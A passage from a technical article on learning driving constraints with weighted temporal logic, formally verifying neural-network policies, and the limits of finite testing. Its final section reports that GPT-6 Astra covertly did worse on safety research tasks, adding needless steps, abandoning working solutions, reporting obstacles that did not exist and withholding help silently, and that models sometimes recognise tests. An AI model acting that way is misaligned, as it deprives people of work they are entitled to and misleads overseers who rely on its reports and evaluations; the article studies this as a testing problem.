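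Robustness is a signed margin that measures how strongly a trajectory satisfies or violates this formula. At each moment, the distance margin is the distance minus 2, and the position margin is the position itself. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, because one bad moment breaks the rule, and "eventually" takes the largest, because one good moment is enough. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. The trajectory satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative, while zero is inconclusive.

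The table shows three short paths, with readings at one-second intervals.

| Path | Distances (m) | Positions (m) | Distance margin | Position margin | Robustness | With weights 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 6, 5 | −10, −4, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 8, 5, 4 | −10, −1, 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 8, 3, 1.5 | −10, 0, 6 | −0.5 | 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Path A never comes closer than 5 metres to the person, so its distance margin is 3. It gets 1 metre past the edge of the crossing, so its position margin is 1. Its robustness is the smaller of the two, which is 1. Path B goes closer to the person but further past the edge, and its robustness is 2. Path C breaks the rule in the last second. A limit on average cost could let considerate driving elsewhere make up for that second, but "always" requires the rule to hold at every moment.

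### What the weights can change

Plain robustness ignores priorities. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example of a task due within five seconds. A system that completes it after one second gets the same robustness as one that takes all five, even if the user would much rather have it early. They therefore attach positive weights to the parts of a formula and to moments in time. In the version that Karagulle and colleagues use, each weight simply multiplies a margin:

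weighted robustness = min(w₁ × distance margin, w₂ × position margin)

With both weights at 1, path B ranks above path A. Raising the position weight to 5 gives path A a score of 3 and path B a score of 2, which reverses the order. A larger weight makes a part matter less here because the score is the smaller of the two weighted margins. Once the position margin is multiplied by 5, it is no longer the smaller one, so distance determines the score.

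No choice of positive weights can score path C above the other two. The smaller of two numbers is negative exactly when at least one of them is negative, and the larger is positive exactly when at least one is positive. Multiplying the numbers by positive weights changes neither fact. Applying this argument to each "and", "or", "always" and "eventually", from the innermost part of the formula outwards, shows that the weighted score always has the same sign as the unweighted one. If a person prefers path C, no positive weights can reproduce that answer, so the learning algorithm has to treat it as an error.

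This guarantee applies when comparing a safe path with an unsafe one. The weights also rank unsafe paths against each other, which matters when every available path breaks some part of the rule. Suppose one path passes the person at 1.5 metres and another stops half a metre short of the crossing. With weights of 1 and 5, they score −0.5 and −2.5, so the car would choose the first and pass too close to the person. Yet these weights come from somebody who preferred path A, which leaves more room. Mehdipour and colleagues avoid this reversal with a formula that gives the more important part the smaller multiplier when its margin is positive and the larger one when it is negative. Engineers who use the simpler formula would have to decide separately which rule the car should break first.

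Rules that require an exact value need special treatment. A full stop means a speed of exactly zero, and the margin for this condition can never be above zero, so every legal stop gets the same score whatever the weights. Karagulle and colleagues replace the condition with a yes-or-no test whose margin is plus or minus infinity, so the other parts of the formula determine how the legal stops rank.

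### Fitting the weights

The algorithm looks for weights that give the preferred trajectory in each pair the higher score. People contradict themselves, so usually no weights fit every answer, and the algorithm tries to fit as many as possible. Karagulle and colleagues prove that searching weights between 0 and 1 is enough. Their simplest method draws 1,000 random sets of weights and keeps the set that fits the most answers.

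They also tried adjusting the weights gradually, as in training a neural network. This requires smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum, which can break the guarantee that a score's sign shows whether a trajectory is safe. With one common approximation at a low sharpness setting, two margins of 0.5 combine to −0.19, so a safe trajectory looks unsafe. A very high setting makes the error negligible, and engineers can always recompute the final scores with the exact minimum and maximum.

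Neither method is certain to find the best weights. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, turn the search into a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem that combines yes-or-no choices with weighted sums. Standard solvers can find a provably best solution to such a program, given enough time. The obstacle is that weights in nested formulas multiply each other. If each second also has its own weight v, the position part of path A's score is w₂ × v₃ × 1, which contains a product of two unknowns. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

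log w₂ + log v₃ + log 1

A larger number always has a larger logarithm, so this step doesn't change which margin is smallest or which trajectory scores higher.

But negative numbers have no logarithm, and path A has positions of −10 and −4 in its first two seconds, so the algorithm first prunes the formula. "Eventually" takes the largest margin, and path A has a positive one in the third second, so the two negative margins cannot affect the result, whatever the weights. Removing all such branches leaves a safe trajectory with only positive margins. For an unsafe trajectory, the algorithm keeps the negative margins, uses their absolute values and swaps minimum and maximum. The solver then chooses the weights that reproduce the most comparisons.

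### Agreement with people's choices

The driving study, first posted as a preprint in 2023, had eight participants and two simulated scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. In each scenario, participants chose one trajectory from each of 50 pairs. All the trajectories obeyed the traffic rule. Karagulle and colleagues fitted the weights to 35 pairs and tested them on the other 15, using ten random splits. They compared their methods with a Bradley-Terry model and a support vector machine, a standard classifier. The table gives the average share of test answers that each method predicted correctly.

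| Scenario | Weighted STL, random search | Weighted STL, gradual adjustment | Bradley-Terry | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 77.0% | 72.4% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 91.4% | Too slow to run | 88.4% | 88.7% |

Differences of one to three points mean little with so few people, but the results suggest that building in the rule barely reduces accuracy. The researchers asked the stop-sign questions twice, and every method did worse on participants who often changed their answers.

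The difference was much larger when one trajectory in each pair broke the rule. Karagulle and colleagues used one participant's answers about the stop sign to test the models on 100 pairs, each with one legal and one illegal trajectory. The Bradley-Terry model chose the legal trajectory 40% of the time and the support vector machine 31%, both worse than chance. Weighted STL chose it every time, which its construction guarantees.

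The two standard models had been trained without any illegal trajectories. When their training data included 50 mixed pairs, they chose the legal trajectory in 87% and 100% of the other 50 pairs. Learning can therefore come close to the written rule when examples of violations are available. But the written rule makes no such errors, and even 50 correct choices out of 50 are compatible with an error rate of almost 6%.

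Participants found comparing 50 pairs tiring. In a follow-up study, *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues chose each question by information gain, the rule that Bıyık and colleagues proposed. With simulated answers, this method took a median of 10 questions, compared with about 25 for random selection. They then asked 11 people in a driving simulator at most 12 questions per scenario, and the fitted weights matched 94% of the answers.

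Each person also compared the top-ranked trajectory with three others: the lowest-ranked, the middle one and a random one. They agreed with the ranking in 79% of answers (about 50 of 63). This is clearly better than chance, but a test that includes the lowest-ranked trajectory should be fairly easy.

### A robot's route and a motor race

The 2025 paper's experiments use no human judgments of behaviour. In the first, a simulated robot had to visit one of two regions, then reach a third, while avoiding a forbidden square. The researchers made up answers about which route was preferred in each of five pairs, then flipped one answer, and finally reversed all five. The robot took a different route each time, so the method responds to small changes in the answers, but the experiment doesn't test whether the routes match anyone's actual preferences.

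The second experiment used finishing orders at the Italian Grand Prix in Monza as rankings. The formula had five parts, for starting position, laps completed, lap times, pit stops and the gap to the car ahead. Karagulle and colleagues fitted its weights to the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races and tested them on the 2025 race. When cars that retired or never started were included, the fitted formula ordered 85.3% of driver pairs correctly in both the training races and the test race. Random search averaged 81.2% on the training races and 78.8% on the test race.

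When the researchers left lap times out of the formula, accuracy rose to 90.2% in training but fell to 64.7% on the 2025 race, well below random search. The solver had a four-hour limit, so even the training results may not be the best possible. Reproducing the most answers evidently doesn't guarantee the best predictions. In a safety application, this kind of overfitting could distort the order among safe trajectories and among unsafe ones, but it could never rank an unsafe trajectory above a safe one.

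### Preferences that no weights can express

The form of the rule also limits which preferences the weights can learn. Suppose three paths are safe. A cautious path has distance and position margins of 4 and 1, a compromise has 2 and 2, and a brisk path has 1 and 4. Under any weights, the compromise scores higher than at least one of the other two. No choice of weights can therefore represent someone who finds the compromise hesitant and prefers both the cautious and the brisk path.

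*Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in general. In its example with four trajectories and a two-part rule, changing the weights can produce only 7 of the 24 possible orders. Writing the same rule twice, joined by "or", leaves its meaning unchanged but adds enough weights to produce all 24. Joining the copies with "and" doesn't help. Nobody yet has a general account of which rewritings work.

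The simulator study took a more practical approach, adding limits on acceleration and jerk that any reasonable driver would meet, solely to have more parts to weight.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

Written rules avoid several problems with learned constraints. Preference comparisons can't show where acceptable behaviour ends, but here the engineers set the limit at 2 metres. They can check a recorded trajectory with simple arithmetic and no cost model, and outsiders can read the rule and object to it.

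The drawback is that the safety part contains only what the engineers thought of. The rule about the crossing has no condition on speed, so it would allow a car to pass 2.1 metres from a child at 60 km/h. People would probably reject that in every comparison, but the weights apply only to distance and position, so the algorithm cannot record the objection. An engineer might notice that the weights fit people's answers poorly, but inconsistent answers also cause a poor fit. Asking the same questions twice helps to distinguish the two causes. If people reliably repeat an answer that no weights can reproduce, the formula probably lacks a condition or a suitable structure.

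Preferences can't correct a rule that is too strict. Suppose the formula forbids crossing a lane marking, but people prefer a car that briefly crosses it to give a cyclist more room. The method will rank that car below every car that stays in its lane, however closely they pass the cyclist. In the driving studies, participants saw only trajectories that obeyed the rules, so they couldn't express disagreement with the rules.

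A simple remedy would be to ask people whether some of the trajectories that follow the rules are acceptable at all. If most people called even one of them dangerous, that would be good evidence that the rules are missing a limit. Engineers could then add the limit to the formula. If they can't define it, they could learn it from people's answers, but the learned limit would have the weaknesses of any constraint learned from comparisons.

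### From a ranking to a moving car

The learned formula ranks complete trajectories, but the car also needs a controller to produce one. The controller can use a model of the car to search for the trajectory with the highest weighted score. If that score is positive, the planned trajectory obeys the rule in the model. Engineers still have to show that a plan with a positive score exists in every situation the car may enter, including when somebody steps out from behind a van, and that the car follows the plan closely enough to obey the rule.

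Suppose the car can stray 0.3 metres from its planned path and its sensors can misplace a person by 0.2 metres. If the controller checks the rule every tenth of a second at 10 metres per second, the car moves a metre between checks and can be up to half a metre closer to a stationary person than it was at the nearest check. These errors add up to 1 metre, so the planned distance must be at least 3 metres to guarantee an actual distance of 2. A moving pedestrian needs a further allowance, which depends on how well the controller predicts people's movements.

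The engineers should check this allowance against unweighted margins, because a weight of 5 makes a real margin of 0.1 metres count as 0.5. A trajectory that someone ranks highly can still break the rule. In the simulator study, one participant's fourth-best trajectory out of 17 did so after the researchers added a little random noise, and it dropped to last place. This may be partly because the rule required a speed of exactly zero, which almost any noise in the speed reading would violate. If the controller is a neural network, the engineers also need a proof about its behaviour on every input it may receive.

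## Proving that a neural-network policy obeys a constraint

A neural-network controller takes continuous quantities such as distances and speeds as input, so it has infinitely many possible inputs, and a million test runs would leave almost all of them untried. Formal verification uses mathematics to check every input in a stated region at once. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides the methods into step-wise ones, which examine a single decision, and multi-step ones, which follow the policy as its actions change the environment. Step-wise tools are more mature. Multi-step verification still has no standard benchmarks, and the computation it requires grows quickly with the length of the run.

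### The property to prove

In the survey's running example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. The engineer wants to show that the policy never chooses "forward", whatever the sensor noise up to a given size. Here the engineer names the forbidden action in advance. With a learned constraint, the cost model determines which actions are forbidden, and the property becomes

c(s, π(s)) ≤ 0 for every state s in the region

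where c is the learned cost of one step and π(s) is the single action that the policy takes in state s. If the cost model is a classifier of safe and unsafe moments, like the one in RLSF, c can be its estimated probability that the step is unsafe, minus one half.

Connecting the policy's output to the cost model's input forms one larger network that takes a state and returns a number. The verifier then only has to show that this number never rises above zero. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this with α,β-CROWN, one of the leading tools. The tool accepts any combination of networks and formulas built from supported operations, including addition, multiplication, trigonometric functions and the common activation functions.

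To check a limit on total cost over a trip, the verifier also needs a model of the dynamics, a function f that gives the next state f(s, a) after action a in state s. The total depends on which states the robot visits, and those depend on how the environment responds to its actions.

Without such a model, the engineer can only cap the cost of each step. If a trip lasts at most 600 seconds and its total cost may be at most 0.5, it is enough to prove that no one-second step has a cost above 0.5/600, or about 0.0008. But if each second of crowding somebody has a cost of 1, this cap forbids crowding entirely, while the original constraint allowed an average of half a second per trip. The cap is also guaranteed only while the robot stays inside the region that the proof covers, and showing that it stays there again requires a model of the dynamics.

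### Interval bounds

Many policy networks alternate weighted sums with the function relu(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Interval bound propagation takes a range for each input and calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer, through to the output. If the property requires the output to be at most zero, an output range entirely at or below zero proves that the property holds throughout the region defined by the input ranges, while a range entirely above zero proves that every state in the region violates it. A range that extends to both sides of zero is inconclusive, because the calculated range can be wider than the true one.

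Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are too wide because it ignores dependencies between terms. For x between 0 and 1, relu(x) − relu(x) is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives each term the range [0, 1] and returns [−1, 1] for the difference. Those bounds allow for one term being 0 while the other is 1, which is impossible because both terms use the same x.

Splitting the input range tightens the bound. On [0, 0.5], each term lies between 0 and 0.5, so the difference lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and the bound is the same on [0.5, 1]. With ten equal slices, the bound is [−0.1, 0.1]. Twenty slices are enough to show that the difference never exceeds 0.05, but no number of slices is enough to show that it never exceeds 0, although this is true.

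### Linear bounds, and when to split

α,β-CROWN keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. It bounds the network's output from above and below by weighted sums of the inputs, which it finds by working backwards from the output. Wherever a neuron's input could be either positive or negative, it replaces relu with one straight line that lies above the function and another that lies below. One such pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, the basic operation in training a network.

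In the example above, x is never negative, so relu(x) equals x. The linear method computes x − x = 0 and gets the exact answer without splitting. Suppose instead that x runs from −1 to 1 and that two separate neurons compute the two terms. On this range relu(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line αx, for any slope α between 0 and 1. The difference is therefore at most

(x + 1)/2 − αx

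When α is 0, this can be as high as 1, no better than the interval bound. When α is 0.5, it equals 0.5 for every x. The tool searches for slopes that make the bound tight, and the α in its name refers to these slopes.

Splitting once at zero removes the remaining gap. When x is negative, both terms are 0, and when x is positive, both equal x, so the difference is always 0. The tool can split an input's range like this, or it can split on a neuron, treating negative and positive inputs to that neuron as separate cases. The β stands for extra multipliers that enforce these cases while the tool calculates the bounds.

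Branch and bound combines these steps. The tool first searches for a counterexample by adjusting inputs to raise the cost. If it finds none, it bounds the whole region. If the bound is inconclusive, it splits the region, bounds each piece, and keeps splitting the pieces it has not certified. The process ends with a proof, a counterexample or, when time runs out, no verdict.

### Counting the boxes

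If a tester cuts the range of each input into ten slices, the input space of a policy with d inputs divides into 10^d boxes. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that many verification papers use as a benchmark have five inputs, which makes 100,000 boxes. This is manageable, since Li, Zhong and colleagues report processing tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 inputs, which makes 10^7056 boxes.

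Real tools split only the boxes whose bounds are inconclusive instead of building such a grid, so a large area where the robot is far from everybody may need just one box. To choose which input to split, they often multiply each input's slope in the linear bound by the width of its range and pick the input with the largest product. If distance has a slope of 3 and a range of 2 metres, and battery level has a slope of 0.1 and a range of 10 points, the products are 6 and 1, so the tool splits distance.

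This saves the most work when the cost is well below zero nearly everywhere. But a good policy may run close to the limit in many situations because doing so earns reward. If the cost is close to zero along a surface that crosses the whole region, a ten-slice grid has very roughly 10^(d−1) boxes touching that surface, and the tool may have to examine them all. The number of these boxes still grows tenfold with each added input. Splitting on neurons has a similar problem, since 30 undecided neurons can produce up to 2^30 cases, or about a billion.

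The region is also hard to define when the inputs are images. Nearly all possible 84 by 84 images are meaningless static, and no list of pixel ranges describes "every picture with a pedestrian in it". Testers usually take one recorded image and let each pixel vary slightly. A proof then covers small amounts of noise in that image, but not an image of the same street taken a second later.

### Following the policy over several steps

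Reachability analysis takes a set of possible starting states and calculates a set that contains every state the robot could be in after one step. It then repeats the calculation from that new set for each later step. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe states, the policy is safe for all the steps calculated.

This is difficult because any looseness in one step carries over to the next. Suppose a robot approaching a line covers half the remaining distance each second, so that a distance of x becomes x − 0.5x. The table shows the distance over time for a robot that starts between 2 and 4 metres away.

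| Time | True range of x | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| 1 second | 1 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| 2 seconds | 0.5 to 1 | −1.5 to 3 |

The true range halves every second, while the interval method's range grows by half. After two seconds, the method can't rule out that the robot has overshot the line by 1.5 metres. As before, this happens because the method treats x and 0.5x as if they could vary independently.

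Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, saw this effect in a simulated quadrotor. An existing tool that passes intervals from step to step returned sets of infinite size in up to 95% of trials. Their tool, DiffReach, represents each set as a linear function of the starting state plus a small interval for whatever the linear part misses, which preserves the relation between x and 0.5x from one step to the next. Splitting the set of starting states into eight parts reduced the volume of the calculated sets by 70% in one test, and the run still took only about five milliseconds.

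The same approach can bound total cost. The engineer links together copies of the policy, dynamics and cost model, one set for each step, then adds up the costs and uses the verifier to bound the sum. If the worst-case total is below the threshold d, the expected total is too. But if the model lets pedestrians step out at any moment, a policy with an acceptable average may have a worst case far above d, so this check wrongly fails many policies when the constraint limits an average.

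Another approach works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which the robot might be unable to avoid them. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hamilton-Jacobi version, which treats wind and other disturbances as an opponent trying to cause a crash. The classical method solves an equation on a grid of states. With 100 points per axis, the grid needs a million points for three state variables and 10^24 for the 12 variables of a quadrotor. Neural networks can approximate the solution without a grid, but the approximation then needs to be verified.

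### Certificates for any length of time

A barrier certificate is a function h of the state that is zero or more in a set of safe states, chosen so that the policy can never take the robot out of that set. It removes the need to follow the robot step by step.

Suppose a robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, and let x be its distance from a stationary obstacle and v its speed. It needs v²/2 metres to stop, so a natural choice is

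h = x − v²/2

which is at least zero exactly when the robot can still stop in time. If the policy chooses acceleration a, then h changes at a rate of −v(1 + a). The certificate requires this rate to be at least −kh for some positive constant k, in every state where h is at least zero. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all.

With k = 1 and a speed of 2 metres per second, h is 2 at 4 metres from the obstacle, and the robot may keep its speed but not accelerate. At 3 metres it must brake at half strength or more, and at 2 metres it must brake fully. The verifier must show that the policy meets this condition in every state where h is at least zero. Because α,β-CROWN works on boxes and this set has a curved edge, the engineer restates the condition as "either h is negative or the policy brakes hard enough" and proves it for every state in a box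 that contains the set.

For a learned constraint, the engineer also proves that c(s, π(s)) ≤ 0 wherever h(s) ≥ 0. Together, the two proofs show that a robot that starts in the safe set satisfies the learned constraint at every later step.

A Lyapunov certificate shows that a system converges to a target state. It is a function V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and whose value falls by at least a fixed proportion at every step. For the robot approaching the line, V = x² works because halving x divides V by four.

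A closely related certificate can limit total cost. Suppose the engineer finds a function W that is never negative and satisfies

W(next state) ≤ W(s) − c(s, π(s))

in every state the robot can reach. Each step's cost is then at most the drop in W during that step. Adding up the steps, the total cost can't exceed the starting value of W, so if that value is at most d for every starting state, the policy meets the constraint. This also works for expected cost in an unpredictable environment if W(next state) is replaced by its average, which makes it a better match for the usual form of the constraint than a worst-case sum.

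Finding the function is the hard part. Researchers often train a neural network to serve as the certificate, but training only makes the conditions hold on sampled states, so the certificate itself needs verifying. Marzari and colleagues observe that this shifts the verification burden instead of removing it. Failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the policy is unsafe.

Engineers can train a policy to be easier to verify. The bounds from α,β-CROWN change smoothly with the network's weights, so training can improve a certified bound as well as reward good behaviour. On a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, Li, Zhong and colleagues report that a model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. Shen and Chou penalised large reachable sets during training and got much tighter sets with only slightly worse performance. When the constraint is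 learned, only the policy should be trained this way, because changing the cost model to make the proof easier would change the constraint that people's answers produced.

### Mapping the unsafe region

When a policy fails verification, one counterexample isn't enough to tell whether it fails in a single unusual state or across a whole region of states. Enumeration methods look for all the states in which the policy violates the property. Exact methods divide the input space into pieces on which the network is linear and calculate the unsafe part of each piece. Marzari and colleagues compare an exact method with three approximate ones: PREMAP, which calculates bounds, and ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, which use sampling.

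| Task | Method | Share of unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical collision avoidance | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Lunar Lander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s |
| Lunar Lander | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| Aircraft rejoining a formation | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
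| Aircraft rejoining a formation | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On the first task, RF-ProVe is about 21,000 times faster than the exact method. The survey suggests using such maps to collect more training data where the policy fails or to hand control to a backup system there. Covering 90% of the unsafe region is enough for collecting data but not for switching to a backup system, since the policy would stay in control in the remaining 10%. A backup system needs an outer bound, which contains every unsafe state and probably some safe ones. Methods for finding such a bound exist, but the survey notes that they scale poorly to large policies.

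The size of an unsafe region also doesn't determine how risky it is. An unsafe region that fills 0.1% of the input space could lie on the robot's route to every front door.

### Policies with a memory

A robot that loses sight of a pedestrian behind a van should remember that the pedestrian is there. Recurrent policies store such information in a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step. The same camera image can therefore lead to different actions, depending on what happened before.

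To verify such a policy, a tester has to know which hidden states can occur. If the tester lets each number in the hidden state take any value, the test will include states that no real history produces. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of this in a small grid world where they could determine the possible hidden states exactly. The policy chose an action leading to a collision in 1.44% of the possible hidden states, but in 23.87% of hidden states drawn at random.

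The RNN-ProVe method records the policy's memories during training and teaches a classifier to recognise those that could really occur. It then draws random memories, keeps those the classifier accepts and counts how often the policy misbehaves. In the small grid world, it estimated a misbehaviour rate of 1.42%, with a stated margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence. A method that bounds the network with linear functions took 223 seconds with a memory of four numbers and 1,051 seconds with eight, and it didn't finish within 45 minutes with twelve. RNN-ProVe took a few hundredths of a second at most, including on tasks where two robots with memories of up to 32 numbers had to push a box together.

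However, the stated margins may be too narrow. In the largest grid world, the classifier was wrong 1.64% of the time and accepted about 13% of the random memories. If it was wrong equally often on the random memories, and every mistake was a wrong acceptance, about 13% of the accepted memories would be impossible, but the stated margin was only 2.61 points. The classifier also learns from memories that arose in training, so it may reject a memory that arises only on an unfamiliar street.

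### How large a system can be verified?

The table lists results from 2026. A result for an environment with a large state doesn't necessarily involve a large network.

| System | Size | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six linked quadrotors (Shen and Chou) | 72 state variables | 100 steps (2 seconds) | Position sets 1.37 times as large as sampled ones |
| Ten-joint arm (Shen and Chou) | 40 state variables | 100 steps (1 second) | Ranges for the arm's tip 1.8 to 2.0 times the sampled width |
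| Same arm, start split into 512 parts | 40 state variables | 100 steps (1 second) | 1.4 to 1.5 times the sampled width |
| Grid navigation (Marzari and Marchesini) | Memory of 4 to 12 numbers | One decision | Linear bounding fails at 12 |
| Box pushing (Marzari and Marchesini) | Memories of 16 and 32 numbers | One decision | Probabilistic estimate only |

The quadrotor result is impressive and took only 0.2 seconds to compute. Sampling can miss extreme states, so the true sets are probably somewhat larger than the sampled ones, and the bounds tighter than the ratios suggest. But two seconds is a short horizon for a robot. When Shen and Chou ran a neural controller for a single quadrotor over horizons up to five times longer than in their main tests, 42% of the calculated sets became infinite. Splitting the starting angles reduced this to 24%. The guarantees also apply only to the model of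 the dynamics, which may be a neural network trained on data, so they don't cover a real quadrotor that drifts more than the model allows.

The networks in such work are small. In a speed comparison, Shen and Chou used a dynamics network with three hidden layers of 96 units. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit for reachability methods of this kind at controllers with hundreds of neurons. Generative motion planners have millions of neurons, and the paper considers it intractable to verify them directly. These planners include diffusion models, which produce a path by gradually removing noise from a random one. The paper leaves the planner unverified and adds a small controller that keeps the robot close to the planned path. Reachability analysis of this controller shows how far the robot can stray from the path, and the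 system can then check whether the whole corridor within that distance is safe. This seems the most practical approach for large policies, though it only works if somebody can state what makes a corridor safe.

Linear bounds fit transformers, the networks behind language models, less well than they fit relu networks, because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and isn't made of straight pieces. Marzari and colleagues add that transformers take in histories of varying length, which makes it harder to define the region to verify. α,β-CROWN supports the individual operations in a transformer, but the bounds it calculates may be too loose to prove anything. Manganaris and colleagues describe the work on transformer and diffusion policies as initial efforts. The language models in the Safe RLHF experiments had seven billion parameters, and none of these results comes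 close to a proof for a network of that size over all the prompts users might send.

### How hard is the problem in theory?

Verifying a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard, because a network can compute a logic formula. For inputs a and b that are 0 or 1, relu(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and 1 − relu(1 − a − b) computes "a or b". With some extra neurons to exclude values between 0 and 1, the network's output can be positive exactly when the formula can be true, and deciding whether a formula can be true is the standard NP-hard problem. Unless P equals NP, no exact method runs in time polynomial in the network's size on every network. Measuring the size of the unsafe region is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the ways to make a formula true.

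These results concern the worst case, and trained policies may be easier to verify than networks built to imitate formulas. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reports that adding a little random noise to the weights of the hard networks doesn't make them easy to verify. By contrast, the simplex algorithm for linear programming is slow on specially built problems but fast once they are slightly perturbed.

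Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, ask whether the problem becomes easy when a network has few inputs. The obvious exact method lists every region on which the network is linear. With d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, there are at most about n^d regions, and each additional hidden layer of the same size adds d to the exponent. For 100 neurons and ten inputs, n^d is 10^20. In an ideal method, the number of steps would depend on d only through a separate factor, as in 2^d × n, which is about 100,000 here.

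They prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, which makes a method of the second kind unlikely. They also argued that the obvious method is essentially the best possible, but that argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a restricted form of the logic problem above, takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation on October 26, 2026. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the new algorithm is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, and that the proof checker Lean has confirmed a version strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Many results in the field relied on the hypothesis. In NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, the computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov estimates that about 50 of his own papers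 could become irrelevant or need revisiting.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't affect the proofs that network verification is NP-hard, #P-hard and W[1]-hard, because none of them depends on the hypothesis. W[1]-hardness rules out methods of the second kind only under a further assumption, which is weaker than the hypothesis. The refutation doesn't contradict that assumption, but theorists can no longer derive it from the hypothesis and have to make it separately. The proof that no exact method can do much better than n^d relied on the hypothesis, so it no longer establishes its conclusion. The refutation doesn't make any existing verifier faster, but it leaves open whether a substantially better exact method exists.

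### When the cost model is wrong

Suppose a delivery company proves that c(s, π(s)) ≤ 0 for every street scene in a region. It no longer needs to test this policy against this cost model within that region, and it can repeat the proof after each software update without asking people for new judgments. But the region will include scenes unlike any that people judged, where the cost model is extrapolating. If the model assigns a cost below zero to squeezing past a wheelchair, the proof is still correct even though wheelchair users will object to the behavior.

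A safety margin would help if the company knew how wrong the cost model could be. If the learned cost never understated the true cost by more than 0.2 in any state of the region, then proving c(s, π(s)) ≤ −0.2 there would also prove that the policy satisfies the true constraint. The company can't get this bound from people's answers, because they cover few scenes and contain little information about severity.

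The company can do somewhat better by verifying the policy against 59 independent samples from a posterior over cost models. If all 59 proofs succeed, the earlier confidence calculation applies to every state in the region, not just to simulated trips. This would still miss a mistake that all the sampled models share, such as a missing feature for wheelchairs.

A verifier can also help people find mistakes in the cost model. The company could use it to search for a state in which the robot passes within half a metre of somebody and the learned cost is still below zero. If it finds one, people can judge whether the scene is acceptable. If they decide it isn't, the company adds their answer to the training data and has to repeat the proof with the corrected model. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the company has ruled out one kind of mistake throughout the region. This method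 works only for mistakes that somebody has thought of and can describe in terms of the robot's inputs.

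## What a finite number of tests can and cannot show

No existing tool can prove how a large language model will respond to every prompt or how a robot will act on every street. Developers therefore test these systems on a limited number of tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI reported a case where the test results depended on how its researchers described the task.

In August, OpenAI staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra did poor work on some safety research. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. To measure the effect, they built pairs of coding tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, the code in each pair was technically identical except for the names, comments and documentation. One version presented the work as safety research and the other as research into making models more capable. Astra completed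 about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

A tester who used only the capabilities framing would have expected about 16% on safety work too. Running ten times as many tasks would have made that estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

The cause remains uncertain. The gap shrank from 6 points to 5 when OpenAI excluded open refusals, and to 4.7 when it also excluded runs in which Astra decided in its written reasoning to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 only when OpenAI excluded every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. This suggests that doubt plays a part, but the exclusions may also have left the two groups with different tasks. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*,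 thezvi quotes a researcher on the project who found that adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half.

The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the automatic graders used in that training rated giving less help without saying so above both openly refusing and fully completing the task. OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader caused the problem. If it did, Astra was meeting a learned standard that differed from the one people intended.

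Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra did.

### Three million clean trips

Testing for rare failures takes a great many trials even when the framing never changes. Suppose a delivery company wants to show that its robot injures somebody on fewer than one trip in a million. If the true rate is p, setting the chance of n clean trips to 5%, as for HC-RLHF's 30 trials, gives

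n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

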